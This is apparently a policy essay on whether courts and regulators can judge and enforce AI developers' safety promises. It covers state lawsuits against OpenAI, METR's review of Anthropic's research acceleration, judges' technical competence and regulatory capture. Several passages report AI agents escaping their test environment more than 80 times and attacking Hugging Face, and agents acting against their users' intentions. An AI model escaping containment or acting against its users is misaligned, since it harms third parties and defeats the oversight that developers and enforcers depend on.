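On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits, which share counsel and large identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also cite incidents in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, acted against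 their users' intentions or committed computer crimes. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents.

Most of the disputed statements are general claims about safety, but the states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a pledge to direct more of its computing power toward safety research. They probably mean its July 2023 commitment to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

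The pledge's exact wording may matter a great deal. The four years do not end until July 2027, and a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 is small compared with what it uses now. OpenAI may therefore have kept the pledge literally through other safety research while abandoning the plan people thought it had announced. A judge who called the pledge broken without checking the amount of computing power could punish a company that had kept it, and one who checked only the amount could overlook a real retreat from the work the pledge was supposed to support.

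The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone has demonstrated that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This policy demand is severe because researchers have no agreed test for such alignment. Depending on how a judge read the word "demonstrated", a resulting order could permit almost anything or ban the work altogether.

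OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for young users and would keep adding to them, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It mentioned parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate versions of its models. This response addresses the complaints about children but not those about agents or computing power.

Together with Florida's case, these suits raise many of the same questions in nine state courts. Having more courts makes a missed breach less likely, because a mistaken dismissal in Kansas does not end the case in Iowa. It also makes wrongful enforcement more likely. A company can change its advertising in one state, but it cannot stop developing a model in just one state, so a single order against development would take effect everywhere.

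Suppose all nine courts considered such an order and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly granting it. If they decided independently, the chance of at least one wrongful order would be about 61 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because judges are likely to follow one another and the cases share lawyers and evidence.

The courts may never decide these questions, because the suits could settle. The claims against OpenAI closely resemble those against Meta, which had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). A settlement would probably change OpenAI's behavior without establishing which of its promises it had broken.

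### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had negotiated the restructuring terms, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, along with the foundation that controls it. The case concerns how OpenAI tests its models before release. It stems from an incident in July, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

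The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

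Bonta's deception claim is more specific than most of those in the other states' suits. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, in research environments secure enough to contain the models. But the company, he alleges, knew its safeguards were inadequate, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. Records from the tests could show who was monitoring the models and what those people knew.

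OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is hard to compare with the tens of thousands of incidents in Florida's motion, which cover a much wider range of misbehavior at two companies. SB 53's loss-of-control category requires developers to report only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report many of these losses of control, and the state needed an investigation to learn the total.

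Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's formal response is due in mid-December at the earliest, because a defendant in California has 30 days to answer after receiving the complaint.

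The complaint's cover page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute but not SB 53. The older laws allow injunctions and apply to public statements and dangerous conduct that a safety framework may not mention. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a very large number of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of a medical implant.

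The nuisance claim also raises policy questions. California courts decide whether an interference with the public is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. Here, a judge would have to weigh the danger of OpenAI's experiments against the benefits of the research, and might dictate how the company tests its models in an order to end the nuisance.

Hindsight could lead to wrongful enforcement. A safeguard can fail even though the company honestly and reasonably called it strong, so the attack alone does not prove deception. The court might also forbid something that safety testing needs. Bonta criticizes OpenAI for removing protections from models during experiments, but evaluators often do this to find out how dangerous a model could be if someone got around its safeguards. If the court ordered OpenAI to keep the protections on, evaluators could miss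 that danger. Ordering better containment of the experiments would avoid this problem.

Enforcers could miss a breach because they lack records. If OpenAI has withheld the records Bonta says it has withheld, he may be unable to show what its staff knew before July, and a court could clear the company for lack of proof. The two sides could also settle for a fine without an account of the 80 incidents, and the public could not then judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

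### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five developers

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Nagle's note for *Just Security*, *Just the Docs* (2026), describes the suit as an attempt to freeze frontier AI development.

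The case depends much less than the others on what any company promised. The plaintiffs sued under the Unfair Competition Law and identified five practices they call unlawful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), these include letting AI systems improve themselves (models building their successors) and developing artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most or all intellectual tasks).

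The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* instead uses the companies' own statements as evidence of danger. It cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI's future has about a 25 percent chance of going very badly. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs argue that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent harm.

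However, a developer that warns of danger has not promised to stop. If a court treated such a warning as grounds for an injunction, the developers that spoke most openly about danger would supply most of the evidence against themselves, and other companies would learn to say less.

According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response by November 13, and formal responses are not due until mid-December at the earliest. Some chief executives of major AI companies have voiced support for slowing development, as Swenson notes, but they may not accept an order that leaves out their foreign competitors.

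The plaintiffs face several legal obstacles. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers already doubted in September that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Each group must first establish standing, perhaps by showing that it diverted staff time. A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law only if some other law forbids it. No California or federal statute bans the development of artificial general intelligence as such, so the plaintiffs would have to show that it violates a more general prohibition.

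Even if they succeed in that, the judge may decline to rule, because California courts can refuse to hear an unfair-competition claim that would require them to settle complex economic policy. An appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how health insurers shared financial risk with medical providers. A court seems at least as likely to refuse to hear a request to halt an industry's most advanced research.

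Wrongful enforcement would be unusually harmful here because the order would cover five leading developers. The order could block useful products and medical research, and perhaps safety improvements that depend on new models. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model, and a broad definition might prevent a company from retraining an existing model to fix a dangerous flaw.

If the court dismisses the case because the plaintiffs lack standing or no law bans the research, the dismissal alone would not mean the court had missed a breach, since no developer promised to stop. The dismissal also would not show that the companies had kept the promises they did make, because the court would not have examined their frameworks or testing records.

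## Can courts and regulators judge technical claims about AI safety?

A court that examined a developer's framework and testing records would have to read the promise correctly, find out what the company did, and judge whether the science supports each side's account. Judges interpret documents every day and can order companies to hand over records, but few have any training in statistics or machine learning. The risk of error therefore depends on which of these three tasks matters most to the outcome.

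### Reading the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Past that threshold, the other dangers in the policy could arrive very quickly. The company crosses it if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that progress has accelerated dramatically. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the earlier rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and it must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling.

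In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 9, it concluded in the safety report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that the company had met it, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", though it had not yet observed the doubling in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both documents can be true, because the safety report covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's research as a whole.

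Suppose someone sued Anthropic for crossing the threshold by August without admitting it. The company's public risk report that month described a substantial speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

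The judge would have to decide what "expect" means. If the word refers to Anthropic's best estimate of its current pace, the company had not crossed the threshold in August. If it also covers the pace Anthropic foresaw for its next models, an estimate just below two might be enough to cross it, because progress was speeding up. The policy sets neither a deadline for the expected doubling nor a required level of confidence.

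The judge would also need a baseline, because the policy compares current progress with a period in which AI contributed little to the research. Anthropic's engineers were already using its coding agent, Claude Code, before the company released it in February 2025. Someone has to decide when AI's help became significant, and that decision could change the measured acceleration.

Anthropic reserves much of this judgment for itself. Under its policy, it crosses the threshold only when it "determines" that it has, and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy. If a court read this literally, a company that never made the determination could never cross the threshold. Courts already face this problem in contracts that let one party decide whether it is satisfied. If they can judge the matter objectively, they usually ask whether a reasonable person would have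 been satisfied. Otherwise, they ask only whether the party was honest. A judge could apply the same rule to a safety framework.

The consequences of crossing the threshold are also open to dispute. Anthropic must get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, but it doesn't have to stop work. A model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold. In November, the company as a whole had crossed it, but its newest released model had not. A judge could reasonably decide either that the review duty had begun or that it would begin only with a later model.

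Anthropic calls this policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific requirements in a separate compliance framework. A California prosecutor would therefore also have to find the same promise in that framework or rely on the older law against deceptive statements.

Small differences in wording can matter a lot. The February 2026 version of the threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the passage in April and explained that readers could have taken it to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity.

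An estimate by Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows how far apart those readings are. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if computing power grows at its old pace, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because ideas become harder to find as research accelerates. Anthropic could therefore have crossed the threshold under one reading when AI doubled its researchers' productivity, but under the other only after a roughly tenfold increase.

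The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed Anthropic's later changes to its thresholds under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A judge deciding whether to fine a company has much less freedom to read rules that way. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the enforcer, but they also hesitate to punish a company that had no clear warning that its conduct was illegal.

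### Finding out what happened

The evidence about Anthropic's acceleration came mostly from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 employees between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

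People outside the company could easily have missed this change in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that an observer who saw only the released models could argue that one new model had brought a jump but the underlying pace was unchanged. The unreleased models rule out that explanation.

METR also checked Anthropic's August report against the private version and other internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa recounts that METR considered "roughly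 two" more informative than "less than two".

METR had learned much less when it had less to work with. In September, Anthropic rated the research risk from Claude Mythos 5.1 as low and judged the model's effect on the company's research to be in line with current trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR's outside testing was consistent with that assessment. Those tests measured what one model could do, so they could not show how quickly the whole company was progressing.

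METR had also reviewed an earlier risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

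In these cases, access mattered more than expertise. The autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks of work, which any large state could staff. Obtaining the records and getting time with employees who could explain them would be much harder.

METR's access depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a more limited review in October, which was based only on the internal risk report, but it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment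 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Courts can compel a company to provide evidence. Once a lawsuit gets past the early motions, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. Judges can protect trade secrets by letting only the lawyers and approved experts see them, as they often do in disputes between competitors. This process is slow, and a company can resist it for months, as OpenAI's dispute with California over the state's subpoenas shows. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report.

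Even full access would not have settled how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it.

### Judging the science

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the same test scores, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A company that wanted to deny the acceleration could hire an expert to defend the lowest estimate, and an attorney general could hire one to defend the highest. The relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic admitted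 in February that ruling out its own threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

American courts screen technical claims by deciding which experts may testify. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to admit scientific testimony only if it is relevant and rests on reliable methods. The Court suggested asking whether others can test the theory, whether it has been peer reviewed, what the method's error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Judges may weigh these factors flexibly and leave weaknesses in admitted testimony to cross-examination.

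METR's estimate would meet some of these criteria better than others. It has a confidence interval, but the interval doesn't cover the larger uncertainty about which method to use. An opposing expert would need the confidential data to repeat the calculation. Researchers also have no generally accepted way to measure how much AI speeds up research. If a judge excluded the estimate for these reasons, the enforcer might have too little evidence left to prove a real breach, which would then go unpunished. If a judge admitted a worse estimate, a developer that had kept its promise could be punished.

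State courts don't all follow *Daubert*. Florida adopted it in 2019, but courts in New York and Illinois still ask mainly whether the relevant scientists generally accept a new method. California applies a version of that test to new scientific techniques and also requires judges to exclude speculative opinions. General acceptance is hard to show when researchers replace their tests every few months, so California, New York and Illinois, the three states with AI safety laws, could be among the hardest places to introduce a new measurement as evidence.

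California's supreme court confirmed in 2020 that a judge, without a jury, decides the facts in claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The same judge therefore decides which experts may testify and which of them to believe.

Judges can also appoint their own experts. Federal judge Sam Pointer did so in 1996, when thousands of women were suing the makers of silicone breast implants. The four scientists spent two years reviewing the evidence and found no reliable link between the implants and the immune and connective tissue diseases that many plaintiffs blamed on them.

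Such appointments are rare. In a survey that Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about a fifth of the 431 federal judges who responded had ever appointed an expert, and many of those had done so only once. Most thought such experts could be useful, but they rarely saw a need for one and didn't want to interfere with the parties' control of the case. Those who did appoint one almost always decided in line with the expert's advice. A neutral expert can therefore prevent a judge's mistake, but if the expert is wrong, the judge will probably make the same mistake.

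### When courts defer to an agency

A judge may have less science to decide if an expert agency has already made a finding. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that required licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would release nothing harmful into the environment. The Commission had acknowledged that this was uncertain, but the Court wrote that a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential" when it examines such scientific predictions.

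*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the federal courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Courts must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they still review an agency's factual findings deferentially. If Congress created a federal AI regulator, judges would interpret the law themselves but would usually accept the regulator's finding that a safety test was inadequate.

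When judges defer to an agency, their own ignorance is less dangerous, but the agency's errors remain. The United States still has no permanent repository for commercial spent nuclear fuel, so the assumption that the Court upheld in 1983 has never been fully tested.

None of this helps much in the current AI lawsuits. An attorney general who sues a company is a party to the case, and the court owes no special deference to a party's view of the science. No agency has made findings for a judge in San Francisco or Florida to rely on. Europe is closer to the *Baltimore Gas* model. EU courts generally overturn the Commission's complex technical assessments only for clear errors, although they can fully reconsider the size of an AI Act fine.

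### How well do judges handle technical evidence?

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues tested judges' understanding of the *Daubert* factors in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). They interviewed 400 state trial judges from all 50 states and asked them to explain how they would apply each factor. About 82 percent showed they understood general acceptance, and 71 percent understood peer review. Only about 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could disprove. About 4 percent clearly understood error rates.

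The surveyed judges did worst on error rates, which would matter in a dispute over AI acceleration. A judge who doesn't understand error rates may treat METR's estimate of 1.9 as proof that Anthropic fell short of doubling, even though the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and so includes 2. However, the survey is 25 years old, and the judges answered without briefs or experts to help them.

In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff sent 144 Florida judges a description of a harassment case in which one side offered a psychological study as evidence. Some judges received a sound study, while others received one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The judges admitted the flawed versions about as often as the sound one. Opposing lawyers in a real case would probably have pointed out the flaw, so the experiment mainly shows how judges decide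 without that help.

Patent cases provide a record of how judges rule on technical questions. Before a patent trial, the judge decides what the disputed technical terms in the patent mean. One specialized court, the Federal Circuit, hears nearly all the appeals. *Practice Makes Perfect?* (David Schwartz, 2008) examined its rulings from 1996 to 2007 and reported that in about 38 percent of the cases, the court found that the trial judge had misread at least one term. Judges with more patent experience did no better.

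In *Courting Specialization* (2009), Schwartz compared these judges with those at the US International Trade Commission, who hear almost only patent and similar disputes. He found no evidence that the specialists were more accurate.

The error rate across all cases was probably lower than 38 percent, because losing parties are more likely to appeal doubtful rulings. A reversal also shows only that a higher court disagreed, which doesn't prove that the trial judge was wrong. Mark Lemley and Shawn Miller found in 2016 that the Federal Circuit reversed trial judges much less often after those judges had served on it temporarily. Lemley and Miller suspect that the appeals judges had become more willing to trust colleagues they knew.

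The patent studies also concern the meaning of technical words, which is closer to reading a safety framework than to weighing scientific evidence. They suggest that judges who specialize in AI would not necessarily read frameworks more accurately than generalists, but they provide little evidence about whether specialists would be better at judging safety tests.

### The expertise available to regulators

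Regulators can hire scientists, but technical expertise and legal power are often in different places.

| Body | Staff and money | Can it demand a developer's records? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2024, under its earlier name | No |
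| California attorney general | Thousands of staff across all areas of law | Yes |

The UK AI Security Institute is unusually well staffed. It has advertised research jobs paying up to about £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn, and it recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. It tests models before and after release, but developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't punish a company that breaks a promise.

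The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar legal position but much less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards rather than enforcing rules. Before the government renamed it in 2025, it hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its safety work. Its tests could help an attorney general, but it can't force a company to take part.

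The AI Office is the only body in the table with both technical staff and specific legal powers over frontier models. Its staff also work on research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act, which means that far fewer than 125 people supervise the most capable models. The office buys some of the expertise it lacks, and in 2025 it sought about €9 million of outside help with evaluating dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. METR also says that it gives the office technical assistance.

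State attorneys general have strong legal powers but few AI specialists. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office said in early 2026 that it was building an AI oversight program. New York's new office and Illinois's audit reports will help only once those states' laws take full effect.

A state can hire outside experts for a particular case, as it would in a lawsuit over a drug or a bridge, but it will have fewer to choose from in AI safety. METR, for example, advises European regulators, works with the UK institute, and has carried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Several enforcers could easily end up asking the same few dozen people for help.

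### Breaches that need little expertise

Supporters of outside enforcement can reply that it doesn't take a scientist to detect most breaches, such as skipping a promised test or publishing a report late. Anthropic, for example, promises to produce a risk report every three to six months and to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. A judge could check both promises using the reports' dates and a list of recipients.

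This reply is right about many promises, and it weakens the argument that courts know too little to enforce any safety promise. A company that skipped a test can't produce the results, and its lawyers can't easily obscure the omission by raising a scientific dispute. Enforcing these promises also gives later investigators better records.

The breaches that are easiest to prove aren't always the most harmful. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. One set of tests was three days late. According to the company, the delay gave staff time to draw better performance from the models and made the tests better. A court could have established that breach quickly, and a fine might have led the company to rush its next tests.

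The same list included a failure that would have been much harder for a judge to assess. Some of Anthropic's tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. A test without them can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' abilities, but a court would have needed an expert to judge whether that was true.

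The easy cases may also become a smaller share of the total. In its current policy, Anthropic no longer sorts models into safety levels with set protections for each. It instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that they have contained a danger. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It promises to hire an outside reviewer about once a year, but only to check whether it followed the main procedures. It could pass that check even if it used a test that its models had learned to recognize.

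## Who can capture an enforcer, and how would it show?

Hiring more experts would make an enforcer less likely to misread a safety test, but it wouldn't make the enforcer independent, because many of those experts have worked for a developer or might want to. Economists and political scientists have studied capture mostly in older industries such as railroads, airlines and banking.

### Theories of capture

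George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea its modern form in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He argued that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. His examples included state weight limits on trucks, which helped railroads, and occupational licenses, which kept out competitors.

Stigler's explanation depends on how gains and losses are spread. Suppose a lenient rule saves one company $50 million a year and costs 100 million people a dollar each. The public loses twice what the company gains. But the company can profitably spend millions on lobbyists, while nobody will give up an afternoon to save a dollar. The risk from a dropped AI safeguard is likewise spread across many people, most of whom never knew the safeguard existed.

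Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the role of information in a 1991 model with a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature doesn't. The agency sometimes discovers them and can either report them or keep quiet. The firm makes more profit if the agency keeps quiet, so it will reward the agency for doing so, perhaps with the promise of a job later.

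Let R be what the firm gains if the agency's staff stay silent. Favors are an inefficient way to pay someone, so suppose that a favor worth one dollar to the staff costs the firm 1 + λ dollars. The firm can then offer favors worth at most R/(1 + λ), and the legislature must reward honest reports by at least that much. If λ is 1, a firm hiding a breach that carries a $1 million fine can offer favors worth up to $500,000. If exposure would cost the firm $1 billion in delayed sales, it can offer up to $500 million, and no legislature would pay its own officials that much to resist.

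Laffont and Tirole conclude that the legislature should respond to the risk of capture partly by reducing what the firm has at stake. This is awkward for enforcing AI developers' safety promises, because smaller penalties give developers less reason to capture the enforcer but also deter fewer breaches.

In a 2006 review of the research, Ernesto Dal Bó defines capture narrowly, as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that supervise them, and broadly, as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The broad definition would count it as capture when a patients' group persuades a regulator to ban a dangerous drug.

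Regulators may be captured without being offered anything. James Kwak, a law professor, argues that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis adopted the banks' outlook because they identified with bankers, admired them and moved in the same circles. Kwak calls this cultural capture. AI oversight could be vulnerable to it because government and company scientists often trained together and move between government and industry. A regulator who once worked for a developer may sincerely find the developer's interpretation of a test persuasive. That interpretation may also be correct, so a shared background alone is weak evidence of capture.

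### What would prove capture?

In 1892, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a client not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost in name only, and that it would side with the railroads more as it aged. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected.

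Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. By their definition, a shift toward an industry's interests counts as capture only if it comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They accept that other groups, including unions and activists, can be captors too.

Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that others could show the claim is wrong. They must also show that policy moved away from that interest and toward a particular group's, that the group intended the change, and that its actions explain an appreciable part of it.

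A ruling one dislikes doesn't meet this standard. Every decision benefits somebody, but those who benefit may have done nothing to cause it, and the enforcer may simply have made a mistake.

A single ruling for a developer is weak evidence of capture, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers have captured one enforcer in ten, and a captured enforcer sides with them 90 percent of the time. An honest enforcer sides with them half the time, because half of the complaints are weak. After one ruling for a developer, the chance that the enforcer is captured rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent. After five in a row, it reaches about 68 percent, but only if the rulings are independent. They might not be, since an honest enforcer might rule for developers five times because the same badly written statute required it each time.

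Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation or with an entirely new system. Whether capture is weak or strong depends on the stakes as well as on the enforcer. In the earlier error-cost example, the same captured enforcer did slight harm when little was at stake and some good when harmful changes risked a catastrophe.

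Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real capture, because companies rarely leave a record of trying to corrupt a regulator. Missing those cases is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding false accusations. But a legislature setting up an enforcer can take precautions without first proving that anyone has tried to capture it.

| Possible captor | What it might want | Likely error | Evidence that would count |
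|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Lenient readings of their promises | Missed breaches | Cases dropped after private contacts, with no new facts |
| Rivals | Cost and delay for a competitor | Wrongful enforcement | Action against one company for conduct the enforcer tolerates in the rival |
| Politicians | Votes, local jobs or a national policy | Either | A reversal of the office's legal position under political pressure |
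| Advocacy groups and their funders | Publicity, fees or a wider cause | Mostly wrongful enforcement | Funders' instructions about whom to sue or how to settle |

### Developers

Developers have the most to gain from a lenient enforcer. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews about industry influence with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts. None of them worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine.

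Industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits now suing five developers. Even so, most of the experts didn't believe developers had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler worried about strict rules that keep out competitors.

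Some of the experts also worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation. The state laws later took that form, but legislators also had a legitimate reason to choose it, because so little was known about the technology. To show capture, a critic would have to prove that a stricter law would have served the public better and that developers' efforts prevented it.

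California's vetoed SB 1047 offers clearer evidence of influence over enforcement. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly asked legislators to stop the state from penalizing developers before any harm had occurred. The next month, legislators moved the bill in that direction by limiting penalties largely to cases in which harm had happened or was imminent. The company argued, however, that officials with little experience of the technology would otherwise dictate safety practices. Whether the amendment would have hurt the public depends on how often those officials would have been wrong, which nobody knew.

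Developers and their investors have since put far more money into politics. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. This spending shows that the donors want to change policy, but not that it has changed any enforcer's decision.

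Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about four policy events between 2023 and 2025. They counted 249 instances. The most common were promoting narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and evading existing laws or interpreting them contentiously. The count measures how often journalists described such conduct when companies were lobbying hard, not how often it worked. An executive who says a rule would stifle innovation may also sincerely believe it.

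*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), however, found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators by controlling information. The study analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about federal AI policy. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law.

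Their result doesn't cover private meetings, which leave no public comment. It also can't rule out the problem in Laffont and Tirole's model, where the firm gains by withholding information. For example, a developer would have no reason to cite embarrassing test results.

Companies also lobby the officials who enforce the law. In a 2014 investigation for the *New York Times*, Eric Lipton found that lobbyists used campaign contributions and corporate-sponsored conferences to press state attorneys general to drop investigations or settle on favorable terms. AI developers could lobby the officials who enforce their safety promises in the same way.

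OpenAI doesn't appear to have captured its state enforcers so far, given how many of them have sued it. Capture could explain California's silence about the Midas Project's accusation, but so could a confidential investigation, a staff shortage, or a belief that OpenAI had read its own framework correctly. Records of the company's contacts with California's enforcers might help tell these explanations apart.

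### Rivals

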